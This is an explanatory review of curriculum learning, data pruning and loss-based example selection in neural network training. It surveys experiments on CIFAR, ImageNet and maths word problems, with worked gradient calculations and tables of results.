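In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images in 100 classes. Each run lasted the standard 35,200 steps. They ranked the images by c-score and combined six families of pacing function with five starting pool sizes, from 0.25 to 80 per cent of the data, and six values of *a*, the time taken to fill the pool as a fraction of the run's length. At the largest value, 1.6, training ends before all the data is in use.

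That makes 180 pacing functions. With each one, they trained networks in easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random order, using three seeds, giving 1,620 models per dataset. They chose the best schedule and stopping point on 5,000 validation images, then measured accuracy on separate test images.

A search of this size will produce an apparent winner even if none of the schedules has any effect. Suppose the accuracy of identical runs varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The average of three runs then has a standard deviation of 0.17 points, and the best of 180 such averages will typically be almost half a point above the true accuracy. Comparing that winner with the average ordinary run would therefore show a spurious gain of almost half a point.

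To correct for this, Wu and colleagues also ran ordinary training 540 times and calculated three baselines:

- the average of all 540 runs;
- the best average among 180 groups of three runs, which gives ordinary training as many chances to be lucky as each order had;
- the average of the three best single runs.

Many schedules in all three orders beat the first baseline, but none significantly beat ordinary training once the baseline allowed for the size of the search. The order made no visible difference. On CIFAR-10, the schedule with the highest average accuracy was a random curriculum, and on CIFAR-100 the best single run also used random order. If the curricula had any small benefit, it came from the growing pool, not the difficulty scores. The team also found no significant gain on FOOD101, a set of 75,000 training photographs of food that are larger than the CIFAR images.

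### Very short training

Wu and colleagues then shortened the CIFAR-100 runs. At 17,600 steps, curricula still gave no benefit. Easy-to-hard order beat ordinary training at 1,760 steps (about five epochs), and by a larger margin at 352 steps (about one epoch). Hard-to-easy order did not help. On FOOD101, easy-to-hard order also had an advantage when training lasted only five epochs.

Difficulty scores explain only part of this gain. In the 352-step runs, random curricula also consistently beat ordinary training, so a small starting pool helped even without sorting by difficulty. Many of the best schedules kept the pool small for much of the run. In 352 steps, a network goes through a pool of 10 per cent of the images ten times, whereas ordinary training shows it each image once. After so little training, the network has learnt very little, and it can learn more from seeing a few images repeatedly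 than from seeing many images once.

The results from the short runs also don't count the computation needed to produce the scores. The version of the c-score that Wu and colleagues computed themselves requires training four extra networks for 30 epochs each. This is far more computation than the one or five epochs of training that the scores improve, so it could save computation overall only if many later runs used the same scores.

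### Wrong labels

In other experiments, Wu and colleagues shuffled the labels of 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the CIFAR-100 training images and recomputed the c-scores. Easy-to-hard order beat ordinary training and both other orders by a wide margin at every noise level.

Mislabelled images tend to get poor c-scores, so most end up at the hard end of the ranking. With 20 and 60 per cent label noise, the best schedules never reached that end. For example, a step function that starts with 80 per cent of the data and has *a* = 1.6 keeps the same 80 per cent until training ends. The network sees those images in random order, so this curriculum amounts to ordinary training on a cleaned dataset.

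With 40 per cent noise, the matching pool would be 60 per cent of the data, a size the search did not include, so the experiment doesn't show whether pure filtering would have won at that noise level too. Comparison with a random curriculum doesn't separate the two effects, because its pool contains wrong labels from the beginning. The right control is random-order training on only the images with good scores, and no schedule in the search beat that control at 20 or 60 per cent noise.

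*CurBench*, a 2024 benchmark, shows a similar contrast between clean and noisy data for a wider range of methods. It compares ordinary training with the best of 15 curriculum methods on each task. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the best method raised accuracy from 69.97 to 71.31 per cent with clean labels, and from 52.14 to 58.56 per cent with 40 per cent noise.

Comparing ordinary training with the best of 15 methods favours the curricula, but probably not by enough to explain the gain on clean data. Each figure is an average of five runs, and ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 0.27 points. If all 15 methods were only as good as ordinary training, the best would look better by about 0.2 points by chance. Some of the 15 methods reweight the loss or filter the signals inside the network, so the best method's gain may not come from easy-to-hard order. One method that did well at every noise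 level used a teacher network trained on the clean labels, which someone with a noisy dataset would not have.

### Why earlier experiments found a gain

Hacohen and Weinshall had reported better results for curricula in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*. Their main test used the small-mammal task of Weinshall and colleagues, with a small convolutional network and 50 repetitions. The network learnt faster and reached higher final accuracy with easy-to-hard training than with ordinary training. A random curriculum did about as well as ordinary training, so the gain in this test came from the difficulty scores. Easy-to-hard training also improved the same network's results on the full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets and on seven classes of cats. The gains were smaller with VGG, a larger network, for which they ran only three repetitions.

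Hacohen and Weinshall were aware that a weak baseline could make a curriculum look better than random order, and criticised the experiments of Weinshall and colleagues for this reason. According to them, starting with a small pool of examples has much the same effect as a higher learning rate. If the learning rate is too low for ordinary training, a curriculum can partly compensate, but raising the rate might have worked as well. Weinshall and colleagues had not tuned the learning rate, so this effect may explain some of their reported improvement.

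Hacohen and Weinshall therefore tuned the learning rate separately for each method on the small network, trying about as many settings for ordinary training as for the curricula. For VGG, they mostly kept a published learning-rate schedule. They repeated ordinary training as many times as they had run the curriculum search and took the best result, much as Wu and colleagues did later. They chose settings by test accuracy, which can inflate results, but confirmed the main findings with settings chosen on separate validation data. A careless baseline is unlikely to explain their gains.

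Other differences between the two studies may matter more. Hacohen and Weinshall got their difficulty scores from a large network trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset, so the ranking contained information from outside the training set. They also used smaller networks, and saw larger gains on harder tasks. Wu and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every method. If curricula need a different learning rate, as Hacohen and Weinshall argue, the shared schedule would have put the curricula at a disadvantage.

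An easy start may help mainly when a network is too small, or trains too briefly, to fit the whole dataset well. This would explain both sets of results, but neither team tested it directly.

### Replications with slower schedules

Rampp and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and on recordings of places such as buses and parks. They used EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, and averaged the difficulty scores over several random seeds to make them more reliable. They ran 264 curriculum experiments on the images and 216 on the recordings, each as long as 50 epochs of ordinary training.

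Unlike Wu and colleagues, they found that order mattered. On average, easy-to-hard curricula did better than random ones, which did better than hard-to-easy ones. The differences were small when the pool filled quickly and larger when it filled slowly. But filling the pool slowly lowered accuracy in every order, so easy-to-hard order mostly limited the damage from withholding data. Only easy-to-hard curricula with the fastest pacing function beat the average of ordinary training on both datasets, and only marginally.

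On CIFAR-10, the best easy-to-hard setting reached 84.4 per cent, compared with 83.9 for the best ordinary run and 83.4 for the average one. On the recordings, it reached 57.7 per cent, below the best ordinary run at 58.3 but above the average of 55.5. Rampp and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best curriculum settings biases this comparison. The CIFAR-10 result was the best of 40 easy-to-hard settings, whereas random order had only eight. More reliable difficulty scores were associated with better curriculum results on CIFAR-10 but made no difference on the recordings.

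The order did affect what the networks learnt. When Rampp and colleagues averaged the predictions of several networks, groups that included curriculum-trained networks tended to beat groups of the same size made up only of ordinarily trained networks. Combining easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy networks worked particularly well, even though the hard-to-easy networks performed poorly on their own.

In 2026, *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* also found no gain over ordinary training. The team sorted CIFAR-10 into five groups of 10,000 images and added one group every 20 epochs. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for two learning-rate schedules, one with a single decay over all 100 epochs and one that restarts whenever a group is added.

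| Training | ResNet-18, single decay | ResNet-18, restarts | VGG-16, single decay | VGG-16, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.20 | 88.30 | 89.57 | 89.48 |
| Random curriculum | 84.44 | 87.30 | 88.05 | 89.01 |
| Easy to hard | 86.13 | 87.53 | 87.86 | 88.75 |
| Hard to easy | 79.94 | 86.43 | 87.18 | 88.64 |

With a single decay, the learning rate has fallen below a tenth of its starting value by the time the network sees the last 10,000 images, so it can learn little from them. Restarting the learning rate improved every curriculum and slightly harmed ordinary training. With restarts, the easy-to-hard ResNet-18 is 0.8 points behind ordinary training with restarts and 1.7 points behind ordinary training with a single decay.

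The curricula also had less training, which may partly explain their lower accuracy. If an epoch is one pass through the current pool, they processed 3 million images in total and ordinary training processed 5 million. The random curriculum had the same amount of training as the sorted ones, however, and easy-to-hard order beat it on ResNet-18 but not on VGG-16.

The ordering helped most at the start. After 20 epochs on the easiest 10,000 images, ResNet-18 reached 69.81 per cent accuracy on the full test set, compared with 61.13 per cent after training on 10,000 random images. This fits the results of Wu and colleagues for short runs. But to find the easiest images, the team first had to train a teacher on all 50,000 images for 30 epochs.

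### Partial reversals

Average accuracy can hide the effect of order on easy and hard examples. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) compares a curriculum that moves gradually from easy to hard examples with a fixed mixture that gives each difficulty level the same total exposure. Average accuracy was sometimes similar, but the curriculum did better on hard examples and the fixed mixture did better on easy ones. Reversing the curriculum improved results on easy examples but worsened them on hard ones, and often lowered overall performance. This may be because models do best on whatever they saw last, in which case the curriculum's benefit comes from ending with hard examples, not from starting with easy ones.

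Ending with easy examples can also work. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* describes a test on CIFAR-10 images placed beside either a black square (easy) or a distracting photograph (hard). Each network trained on 25,000 images of each kind, using each image once, at a constant learning rate. The best schedule used easy images for the first 35 per cent of training, hard ones for the next 50 per cent, and easy ones again for the rest. It beat both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy order.

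The clearest recent evidence for easy-to-hard order comes from language models that had already finished pretraining. In *Level Up*, Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. They first ranked a series of models from weakest to strongest and looked for "transitional" problems, which every model above a certain level solves and every model below it fails. They used that level as the problem's difficulty. This method excludes any problem that a weaker model solves and a stronger one fails.

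Inamdar and colleagues built such series from models of different sizes, from successive stages of one model's training, and from one model given different numbers of worked examples in its prompt. In all three cases, training on the transitional problems from easy to hard gave better results on unseen problems than training on them in random or reverse order. The margin was smallest for the series based on worked examples. Because the random and reverse orders also used transitional problems, selection alone cannot explain the advantage. Easy-to-hard training on transitional problems also beat curricula based on c-score, problem length and number of solution steps, but those comparisons used different sets of problems and so mix the effects of selection and order.

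The result applies to small models and modest amounts of training, where Wu and colleagues also found a benefit. It may also depend on how well the difficulty levels match the model, since *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* found no consistent advantage from easy-to-hard order on artificial deduction problems.

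## Why does training on mastered examples waste compute?

Training on an example that the model already predicts almost perfectly takes as much computation as training on any other, but it hardly changes the model. A cumulative curriculum trains on these examples the most. On standard image datasets, researchers have removed between 20 and 90 per cent of the examples with little or no loss of accuracy. They have had less success identifying which examples can be removed without harming the model.

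### A small gradient at full price

A classifier gives each class k a number z_k, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

If c is the correct class, the loss L is −ln p_c, which equals −z_c + ln Σ_j exp(z_j). Its derivatives are

∂L/∂z_c = p_c − 1 for the correct class, and ∂L/∂z_k = p_k for each of the others.

A training step therefore pushes the correct logit up with a strength of 1 − p_c, where p_c is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. When p_c is 0.6, the strength is 0.4. When p_c is 0.99, it is 0.01, a fortieth as much. The downward pushes on the other logits add up to the same amount, so they shrink too.

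The chain rule gives the parameter gradient as the sum of these derivatives, each multiplied by the gradient of its logit. The ratio of 40 is exact for the correct logit but a rough guide for the parameters, because one example's logits may be more sensitive to the parameters than another's.

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) showed in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* that when example j is removed from a batch, the rate at which the loss on any other example falls changes by at most c‖g_j‖, where g_j is the gradient of example j's loss and c does not depend on j. An example with a tiny gradient can therefore teach the model very little about other examples in that step, including held-out ones. A large gradient does not guarantee that an example teaches the model much, because large gradients may cancel each other out.

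Training on an example takes the same amount of computation however small its gradient is, because the model still needs a forward pass to compute the prediction and a backward pass to compute the gradient. In *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics*, Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues (2026) found that the backward pass took almost exactly twice as much computation as the forward pass.

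Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 80 of the images in a batch of 100, and 0.6 on the other 20. The 80 mastered images take 80 per cent of the computation but supply only 9 per cent of the total gradient on the correct logits (0.8 out of 8.8). They also make the step smaller, because training averages the gradient over the whole batch. A higher learning rate could make up for the smaller step, but it would not recover the computation used on the mastered images.

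With cross-entropy loss, the gradient from a mastered example never quite reaches zero, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1. But in reinforcement learning, a problem the model always solves can give no training signal at all.

### How a curriculum adds repetitions

Take the linear pacing function from earlier, with a pool that starts at 20 per cent of the data and reaches all of it after 80 per cent of the training. Give it the same computation as 100 epochs of ordinary training. At time t, measured in epochs, the pool holds a fraction 0.2 + 0.01t of the data until t = 80, and everything after that. When the pool holds a fraction s of the data, each example in it comes up 1/s times per epoch on average. The expected number of presentations for the easiest examples is

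∫₀⁸⁰ dt / (0.2 + 0.01t) + 20 = 100 ln(1/0.2) + 20 ≈ 181.

The hardest example enters at epoch 80 and comes up about 20 times. An example at position q in the ranking, from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), comes up about 100 ln(1/q) + 20 times if q is above 0.2.

| Position in the ranking | Epoch of entry | Presentations in the curriculum | Presentations in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 20 per cent | 0 | 181 | 100 |
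| 40 per cent | 20 | 112 | 100 |
| 60 per cent | 40 | 71 | 100 |
| 80 per cent | 60 | 42 | 100 |
| Hardest | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The easiest fifth of the data takes 36 per cent of the computation and the hardest fifth takes 6 per cent. Much of the repetition comes early. After ten epochs, the network has already trained on each image in the starting pool about 41 times, although networks classify many images correctly after three or four presentations.

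If the curriculum instead goes through its pool only once per epoch, the total computation falls to the equivalent of 68 ordinary epochs, but the easiest fifth of the examples still takes 29 per cent of that computation.

### How much of a dataset is redundant?

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted a *forgetting event* each time a network got an image wrong after getting it right the previous time it came up in a batch. They called an image unforgettable if the network learnt it at some point and had no forgetting event afterwards. The images that were unforgettable in all five of their runs made up 91.7 per cent of MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), 75.3 per cent of a version of MNIST with the pixels shuffled in a fixed pattern, and 31.3 per cent of CIFAR-10.

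They then trained new networks without the least-forgotten images. Accuracy held up after they removed 80 per cent of MNIST, 50 per cent of shuffled MNIST or 30 per cent of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, removing random images instead lowered accuracy quickly. On both versions of MNIST, the share they could remove was smaller than the share the network never forgot, so training still required some of those never-forgotten images. A superfluous image can become necessary once similar ones are removed.

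Paul and colleagues scored each training example by the length of its error vector, p − y, where p is the network's predicted class probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They averaged this score, called EL2N, over ten networks after a few epochs of training. Removing the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest scores slightly improved accuracy, and removing the lowest-scoring quarter of CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, confirmed the work overall, but not its claims about gradient scores from untrained networks, which had resulted from a software bug.

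A smaller share of images can be dropped from ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, perhaps because its creators had already filtered out uninformative pictures. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found that most existing scores worked poorly on it. With the best ones, they could discard 20 per cent of the images without losing accuracy. Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, report that newer methods have raised this to between 25 and 30 per cent. They also estimate that researchers trained about 46,000 models on ImageNet between 2017 and 2025, using 5.5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Leaving out a quarter of the images in every run would have saved about 1.4 gigawatt-hours, minus the electricity used to choose them.

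The share of examples that can be removed also depends on what the model already knows. When Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, a tenth of CIFAR-10 was enough to match the result from the whole dataset. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *OrderDP* that the share is hard to predict for a new dataset.

### Does a low score identify the redundant images?

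A dataset can contain more images than a network needs, even if no particular image is redundant. Using forgetting counts and EL2N scores, Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, removed about 40 per cent of CIFAR-10 and 90 per cent of MNIST with negligible loss of accuracy. Removing the same proportions at random gave accuracy only about two percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, and the gap was smaller on MNIST. Much of what the scores removed could therefore have been chosen at random. The scores are still useful, because for a network with 95 per cent accuracy, losing two points would mean 40 per cent more errors.

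When Freese and Theunissen removed nearly all the examples, removing them at random worked better than using either score. The same happens in a comparison from *Adaptive Dataset Quantization* (2025), which gives test accuracy in per cent after removing images at random, by lowest EL2N score, or by a method called D².

| Images removed | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, EL2N | CIFAR-10, D² | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, EL2N | ImageNet, D² |
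|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.45 | 95.45 | 95.45 | 73.54 | 73.54 | 73.54 |
| 50% | 93.40 | 94.80 | 94.91 | 70.34 | 67.17 | 71.82 |
| 75% | 89.37 | 80.68 | 92.54 | 63.28 | 40.87 | 66.83 |
| 87.5% | 80.15 | 35.19 | 87.88 | 53.34 | 15.99 | 58.01 |

D² takes similarity into account. It picks high-scoring images one at a time and lowers the scores of similar images after each pick. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Pruning by Information Maximization*, write the same idea as a single objective. Let X_z be 1 if image z stays in the dataset and 0 if it goes, I(z) its individual score, and K_{z,s} the similarity of images z and s. For a fixed number of images, their method looks for the selection that maximises

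Σ_z X_z I(z) − α Σ_{z,s} K_{z,s} X_z X_s,

where α sets the penalty for overlap. Suppose two nearly identical images score 1.0 each and a different one scores 0.7. Ranking by score alone would keep the two lookalikes. If keeping both carries a penalty of 0.9, the pair is worth 1.1, while one lookalike plus the different image is worth 1.7. A score for each image on its own misses this kind of redundancy.

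### Stopping once the model has learnt an example

Pruning before training is a harsher test than the case against mastered examples requires. An example may be necessary for the first ten epochs and useless for the next ninety. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-dependent Early Stopping*, tested this directly by skipping the backward pass for an example once its loss had settled. If L_t is the loss after epoch t, they treat the example as mastered when

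|L_t − 2L_{t−1} + L_{t−2}| < δ.

This quantity measures how much the change in the loss differs from one epoch to the next. With losses of 0.021, 0.020 and 0.0195 in three successive epochs, it is 0.0005, below the threshold of 0.001 that they used for the CIFAR datasets.

The number of mastered images was nearly the same whether or not the network kept training on them, so most did not need further training to stay mastered. In four ImageNet runs, the method skipped 29 to 34 per cent of the backward passes, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, it skipped about 41 per cent on average.

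The forward pass still has to run on every image to measure its loss, which limits the savings. Shoeb and colleagues refined the method and skipped 53.6 per cent of the backward passes on CIFAR-10, reducing total computation by 35.7 per cent. Accuracy was 94.85 per cent, compared with 95.03 per cent for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by almost one percentage point for similar savings.

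These savings alone do not prove that the skipped examples were the redundant ones. In *Progressive Data Dropout*, M S, Hao and colleagues (2025) dropped images that the network predicted with high confidence, then used the full dataset again in the last epoch. As a control, they dropped the same number of images in each epoch but chose them at random, and this version reached the highest accuracy in their experiments. They suggest that random dropping keeps the training data representative, whereas dropping confidently predicted images skews it and may give noisy images too much influence.

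By contrast, Yuan and colleagues found that, at equal compute savings, dropping random images in each epoch lowered accuracy significantly, while dropping mastered ones did not. The two teams used different training schedules and defined mastery differently, one by confidence and the other by a stable loss. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Ordinary training clearly does more backward passes than it needs, but it remains unsettled how much better than chance these rules are at finding the unnecessary ones.

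### Reasons to revisit mastered examples

A model can classify an example correctly without having mastered it. Toneva and colleagues counted an image as learnt as soon as the network ranked the correct class first. With ten classes, that can happen when the correct class has a probability just above 10 per cent. Even at 60 per cent, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct logit still has a magnitude of 0.4. A rule that dropped every correctly classified image would therefore discard a lot of useful training.

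Even when a network is already confident, further training widens the margin, the gap between the correct logit and the highest of the others. With two classes, a probability of 0.99 corresponds to a margin of 4.6 and a probability of 0.999 to a margin of 6.9. A wider margin makes it less likely that a small change in the image or the parameters will flip the answer. Toneva and colleagues cite a proof that, with continued training, a linear network that can separate the classes perfectly eventually reaches the widest possible margin. The examples nearest the boundary determine that solution, and they think forgettable images play this role in deep networks. This is a reason to repeat images that the network has only just learnt, but a much weaker reason to repeat the easiest ones, which are usually far from the boundary.

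The usual argument for keeping easy data in a curriculum is that models can forget what they have mastered. An experiment by Toneva and colleagues suggests that this argument is weakest for the easiest images. They trained a network alternately on 5,000 unforgettable CIFAR-10 images and 5,000 forgettable ones, switching every 20 epochs. The network forgot very little about the unforgettable images while it trained on the forgettable ones. While it trained on the unforgettable images, it forgot the others more severely than in a control experiment with two random sets. Training on hard images seems to help the network remember easy ones, but not the other way round.

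When training skips a set of examples, the update loses the sum of their gradients divided by N, and this sum can be large even if each gradient is small. Shoeb and colleagues checked the gradients of 300 randomly chosen skipped images every 20 epochs. On average, 47 per cent were above the limit that their calculation had assumed for a mastered example, and a minority were much larger, so a settled loss does not guarantee a small gradient. They did not measure the sum for all the skipped images, which matters more for the direction of training than the individual gradients do.

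Easy examples can also keep training steady and the data representative. Paul and colleagues suspect that networks trained only on the highest-scoring images fail because whole groups of ordinary images are missing. Sorscher and colleagues derived a similar result mathematically for a simple linear classifier. Keeping the hard examples, which show exactly where the boundary lies, worked best only when data was plentiful. When it was scarce, keeping the easy ones worked better because they show roughly where the boundary lies. A network trained on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern. On ImageNet, pruning with any of the scores they tested also made the classes less balanced, which lowered accuracy until they corrected for it.

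Easy batches also give less noisy gradients, but this is a weaker reason because the advantage fades early in training. Image training often crops, flips or masks each picture at random, so a model shown a picture 181 times does not see identical copies.

These are good reasons to occasionally revisit mastered examples and to bring back any the model has forgotten, but they do not justify training on the easiest examples nine times as often as on the hardest.

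### Redundancy in a single pass

Training can use a lot of computation on text that a language model already predicts well, even when the model sees each document only once. One cause is near-duplicates, such as copies of the same news story or software licence on many websites. Once the model has learnt the content from earlier copies, another copy is much like a repeated example. Wilson and colleagues cite several studies that found substantial redundancy in very large datasets.

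Predictable text also wastes compute. A language model makes a separate prediction for each token, and the derivative for the correct token is again p − 1. Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens, and the model gives 900 of them a probability of 0.99 and the other 100 a probability of 0.1. The 900 easy tokens take about 90 per cent of the computation but contribute only about 9 per cent of the total size of these derivatives (9 out of 99). The model needs the easy tokens as context to predict the hard ones, so they can't simply be deleted, whereas a near-duplicate document can be left out entirely.

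A model may learn little even from new text. In the linear classifier that Sorscher and colleagues analysed, each additional random example gives less information about the boundary than the one before. They see a similar pattern in large language models, where lowering the loss from about 3.4 to 2.8 takes ten times as much data, and conclude that many training examples are highly redundant. Slow progress in the average loss is weaker evidence of redundancy than the pruning experiments, because a model could learn a great deal about a rare subject from one document while its average loss barely changed.

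A second pass over the same data is not always wasted. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues in which language models trained repeatedly on a limited set of text did about as well as models without that limit.

### Noisy examples are a separate problem

Noisy examples also waste computation, but by pushing the model hard in the wrong direction. If the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.05, the push towards that label has a strength of 0.95. Removing mastered examples saves computation and at best leaves accuracy about the same, while removing noisy ones can raise accuracy. The two kinds tend to be at opposite ends of a difficulty ranking, so a method that removes one tends to keep the other.

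The curriculum in the exposure calculation shows the hardest examples less often than ordinary training does, which reduces one problem, but it shows the easiest more often, which worsens the other.

Removing easy examples first can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong. Freese and Theunissen gave 30 per cent of the training images wrong labels. When they removed the lowest-scoring (easiest) images first, accuracy collapsed, because the mislabelled images had high scores and stayed until last. Removing the highest-scoring images first improved accuracy at the start. With EL2N scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this did about as well as an ideal ranking that removed all the mislabelled images first.

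Noisy examples can lower accuracy even in datasets that researchers treat as clean. Paul and colleagues ranked the images in CIFAR-10 by difficulty, using the EL2N score, and trained networks on a sliding window of 40 per cent of them. Accuracy rose as the window moved towards harder images, but the best window left out about 500 of the hardest. Many of the highest-scoring images were mislabelled, unusual or taken from odd angles. When the researchers randomised 10 per cent of the labels, the best window left out more of the highest-scoring images.

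A high score alone cannot show whether an example is mislabelled or is correct but rare, and the model may need to see a rare example again. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) uses forgetting to tell them apart. A network trains on one part of the data and then on another, while the experimenter records when it starts to get each example from the first part wrong. It forgets mislabelled examples quickly and seemingly rare ones more slowly. The test needs a second set of data that the network has not yet seen, and so does RHO-LOSS, which tries to separate noisy from learnable examples during training.

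## What goes wrong when training picks the examples with the highest loss?

Training on the examples with the highest loss skips those the model has already learnt, but much of the training then goes to mislabelled examples and unusual ones that matter little at test time. Early versions of this method sped up the training of image networks on small, mostly clean datasets. When labels are noisy, always choosing the examples with the highest loss can be far worse than training in random order. Gradient-norm importance sampling works better in this case because it gives less weight to the examples it draws most often.

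### Ranking by the last known loss

Loss-based selection is the most direct remedy for redundancy. Loshchilov and Hutter (2015), in *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks*, stored the latest loss of every training example and sorted all N examples from highest to lowest. They then drew each batch at random, giving the example at rank i the probability

p_i = s^(−i/N) / Σ_j s^(−j/N).

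In a large dataset, the top-ranked example is about s times as likely to be selected as the bottom-ranked one. Later researchers mostly use "online batch selection" to mean a version that doesn't store losses. At each step, it draws a large random batch, scores the examples and trains on only some of them.

On MNIST, selecting high-loss examples more often sped up two standard optimisers, AdaDelta and Adam, by a factor of about five. The speedup fell to a factor of three after Loshchilov and Hutter tuned the settings of both ordinary and selective training. With very strong selection (s = 10^8), the loss fell very fast for ten epochs, then stopped falling and sometimes diverged. Recomputing all the losses every second epoch largely solved this, so out-of-date rankings were probably the cause. In preliminary tests on CIFAR-10, the method did no better than ordinary shuffled training.

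### Selective-Backprop

Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*, used current losses instead. Their method, Selective-Backprop, runs a forward pass on each example and finds the percentile of its loss among recent losses. It then selects the example with probability

P = (percentile)^β,

where the percentile runs from 0 to 1. Once it has selected enough examples to fill a batch, it runs the backward pass on those alone. On average it selects a share 1/(β + 1) of the data, or a third when β = 2.

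Skipping the low-loss examples changed the direction of the gradient surprisingly little. On CIFAR-10, a gradient computed from only the 10 per cent of images with the highest losses had the same sign as the full gradient in over 80 per cent of its components. After the first epoch, it was also closer in direction to the full gradient than a gradient computed from a random 10 per cent of images.

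### Gradient-norm importance sampling

In *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018) wanted to reduce the noise in gradients without changing their average direction. Their method draws a large batch of B examples uniformly, then samples a smaller batch from it with probabilities q_i proportional to the length (norm) of each example's gradient. Computing those lengths exactly would require a backward pass for every example, so they estimate the lengths from the gradient at the last layer, which needs only a forward pass. For a softmax classifier, the estimate is the length of p − y, as in the EL2N score.

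Sampling large gradients more often would bias the training step, so the method multiplies each sampled gradient by w_i = 1/(B q_i). The expected result is

Σ_i q_i · (1/(B q_i)) · ∇f_i = (1/B) Σ_i ∇f_i,

which is the average gradient of the large batch. At the start of training, all gradients have similar lengths and there is little to gain, so the algorithm samples uniformly until it expects a large enough reduction in noise.

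### Selection probabilities for five images

Suppose a batch holds five of the ten images from the earlier example, and there are only two classes. Image I still has the wrong label. The table gives each image's chance of being picked per draw under ranked selection (s = 100) and gradient-norm sampling, and its chance of being selected at all under Selective-Backprop (β = 2).

| Image | Probability given to its label | Loss | Ranked selection | Selective-Backprop | Gradient-norm sampling | Weight on its gradient |
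|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.5% | 4% | 0.9% | 22.8 |
| H | 0.90 | 0.11 | 3.8% | 16% | 4.4% | 4.56 |
| J | 0.60 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 36% | 17.5% | 1.14 |
| F | 0.22 | 1.51 | 24.2% | 64% | 34.2% | 0.58 |
| I (wrong label) | 0.02 | 3.91 | 60.8% | 100% | 43.0% | 0.47 |

All three methods nearly ignore example E, as they should, but they also favour example I, which is mislabelled. A rule that always picked the two examples with the highest loss would train on F and I.

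Sampling in proportion to the loss itself would draw I about 65 per cent of the time. The loss has no upper limit, whereas the gradient with respect to a logit never exceeds 1, so the loss exaggerates how much the worst examples affect the model. On CIFAR-100, Katharopoulos and Fleuret found that sampling by loss made the gradient noisier than uniform sampling did, especially early in training.

### The original speedups

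Jiang and colleagues measured how long training took to come within 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the final error of ordinary training. Selective-Backprop was 3.4 to 3.5 times as fast as ordinary training on SVHN, a set of about 600,000 photographed house numbers, but only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and about 1.2 times as fast on CIFAR-100. Reusing old losses for two epochs out of three made it up to five times as fast on SVHN. Stronger selection sped up learning but could raise the final error, and in very long runs ordinary training reached the lowest error.

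Katharopoulos and Fleuret gave each method the same amount of time. Importance sampling lowered the test error from 8.7 to 7.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 34 to 32 per cent on CIFAR-100. The gain was larger when they fine-tuned a pretrained network on photographs of indoor scenes, where half an hour of training gave an error of 28.1 per cent instead of 33.7. A pretrained network classifies many images correctly almost from the start, so importance sampling can skip more of them.

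Jiang and colleagues also reported that Selective-Backprop was up to 1.8 times as fast as importance sampling. But their version of importance sampling scored examples by their loss and left out the weights, so the comparison doesn't apply to the method Katharopoulos and Fleuret recommended.

### Wrong labels rise to the top

A network first learns patterns that many examples share. A wrong label usually contradicts those patterns, so the example's loss can rise while the model improves. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) shows this on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on the mislabelled training images first fell, then rose to 100 per cent as the network memorised the wrong labels. Such images stay near the top of any ranking by loss, so training keeps selecting them until the network has memorised their labels. Loss-based selection probably speeds up the memorising,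 because the network trains on these images more often.

In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) gave 10 per cent of the training images random labels. At each step, they drew ten times as many images as they needed and trained on the top tenth. Each draw therefore contained, on average, nearly enough mislabelled images to fill the training batch. The overwhelming majority of the images with the highest losses or gradients were mislabelled.

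Selective-Backprop is less extreme. If a share ν of the labels is wrong and the mislabelled examples have the highest losses, they make up 1 − (1 − ν)^(β+1) of the examples it selects. With β = 2, they make up 3 per cent of the selection when 1 per cent of labels are wrong, 27 per cent when 10 per cent are wrong, and 49 per cent when 20 per cent are wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested these three noise levels on CIFAR-10. The final error was similar to that of ordinary training with 1 and 10 per cent of labels wrong, and higher with 20 per cent wrong.

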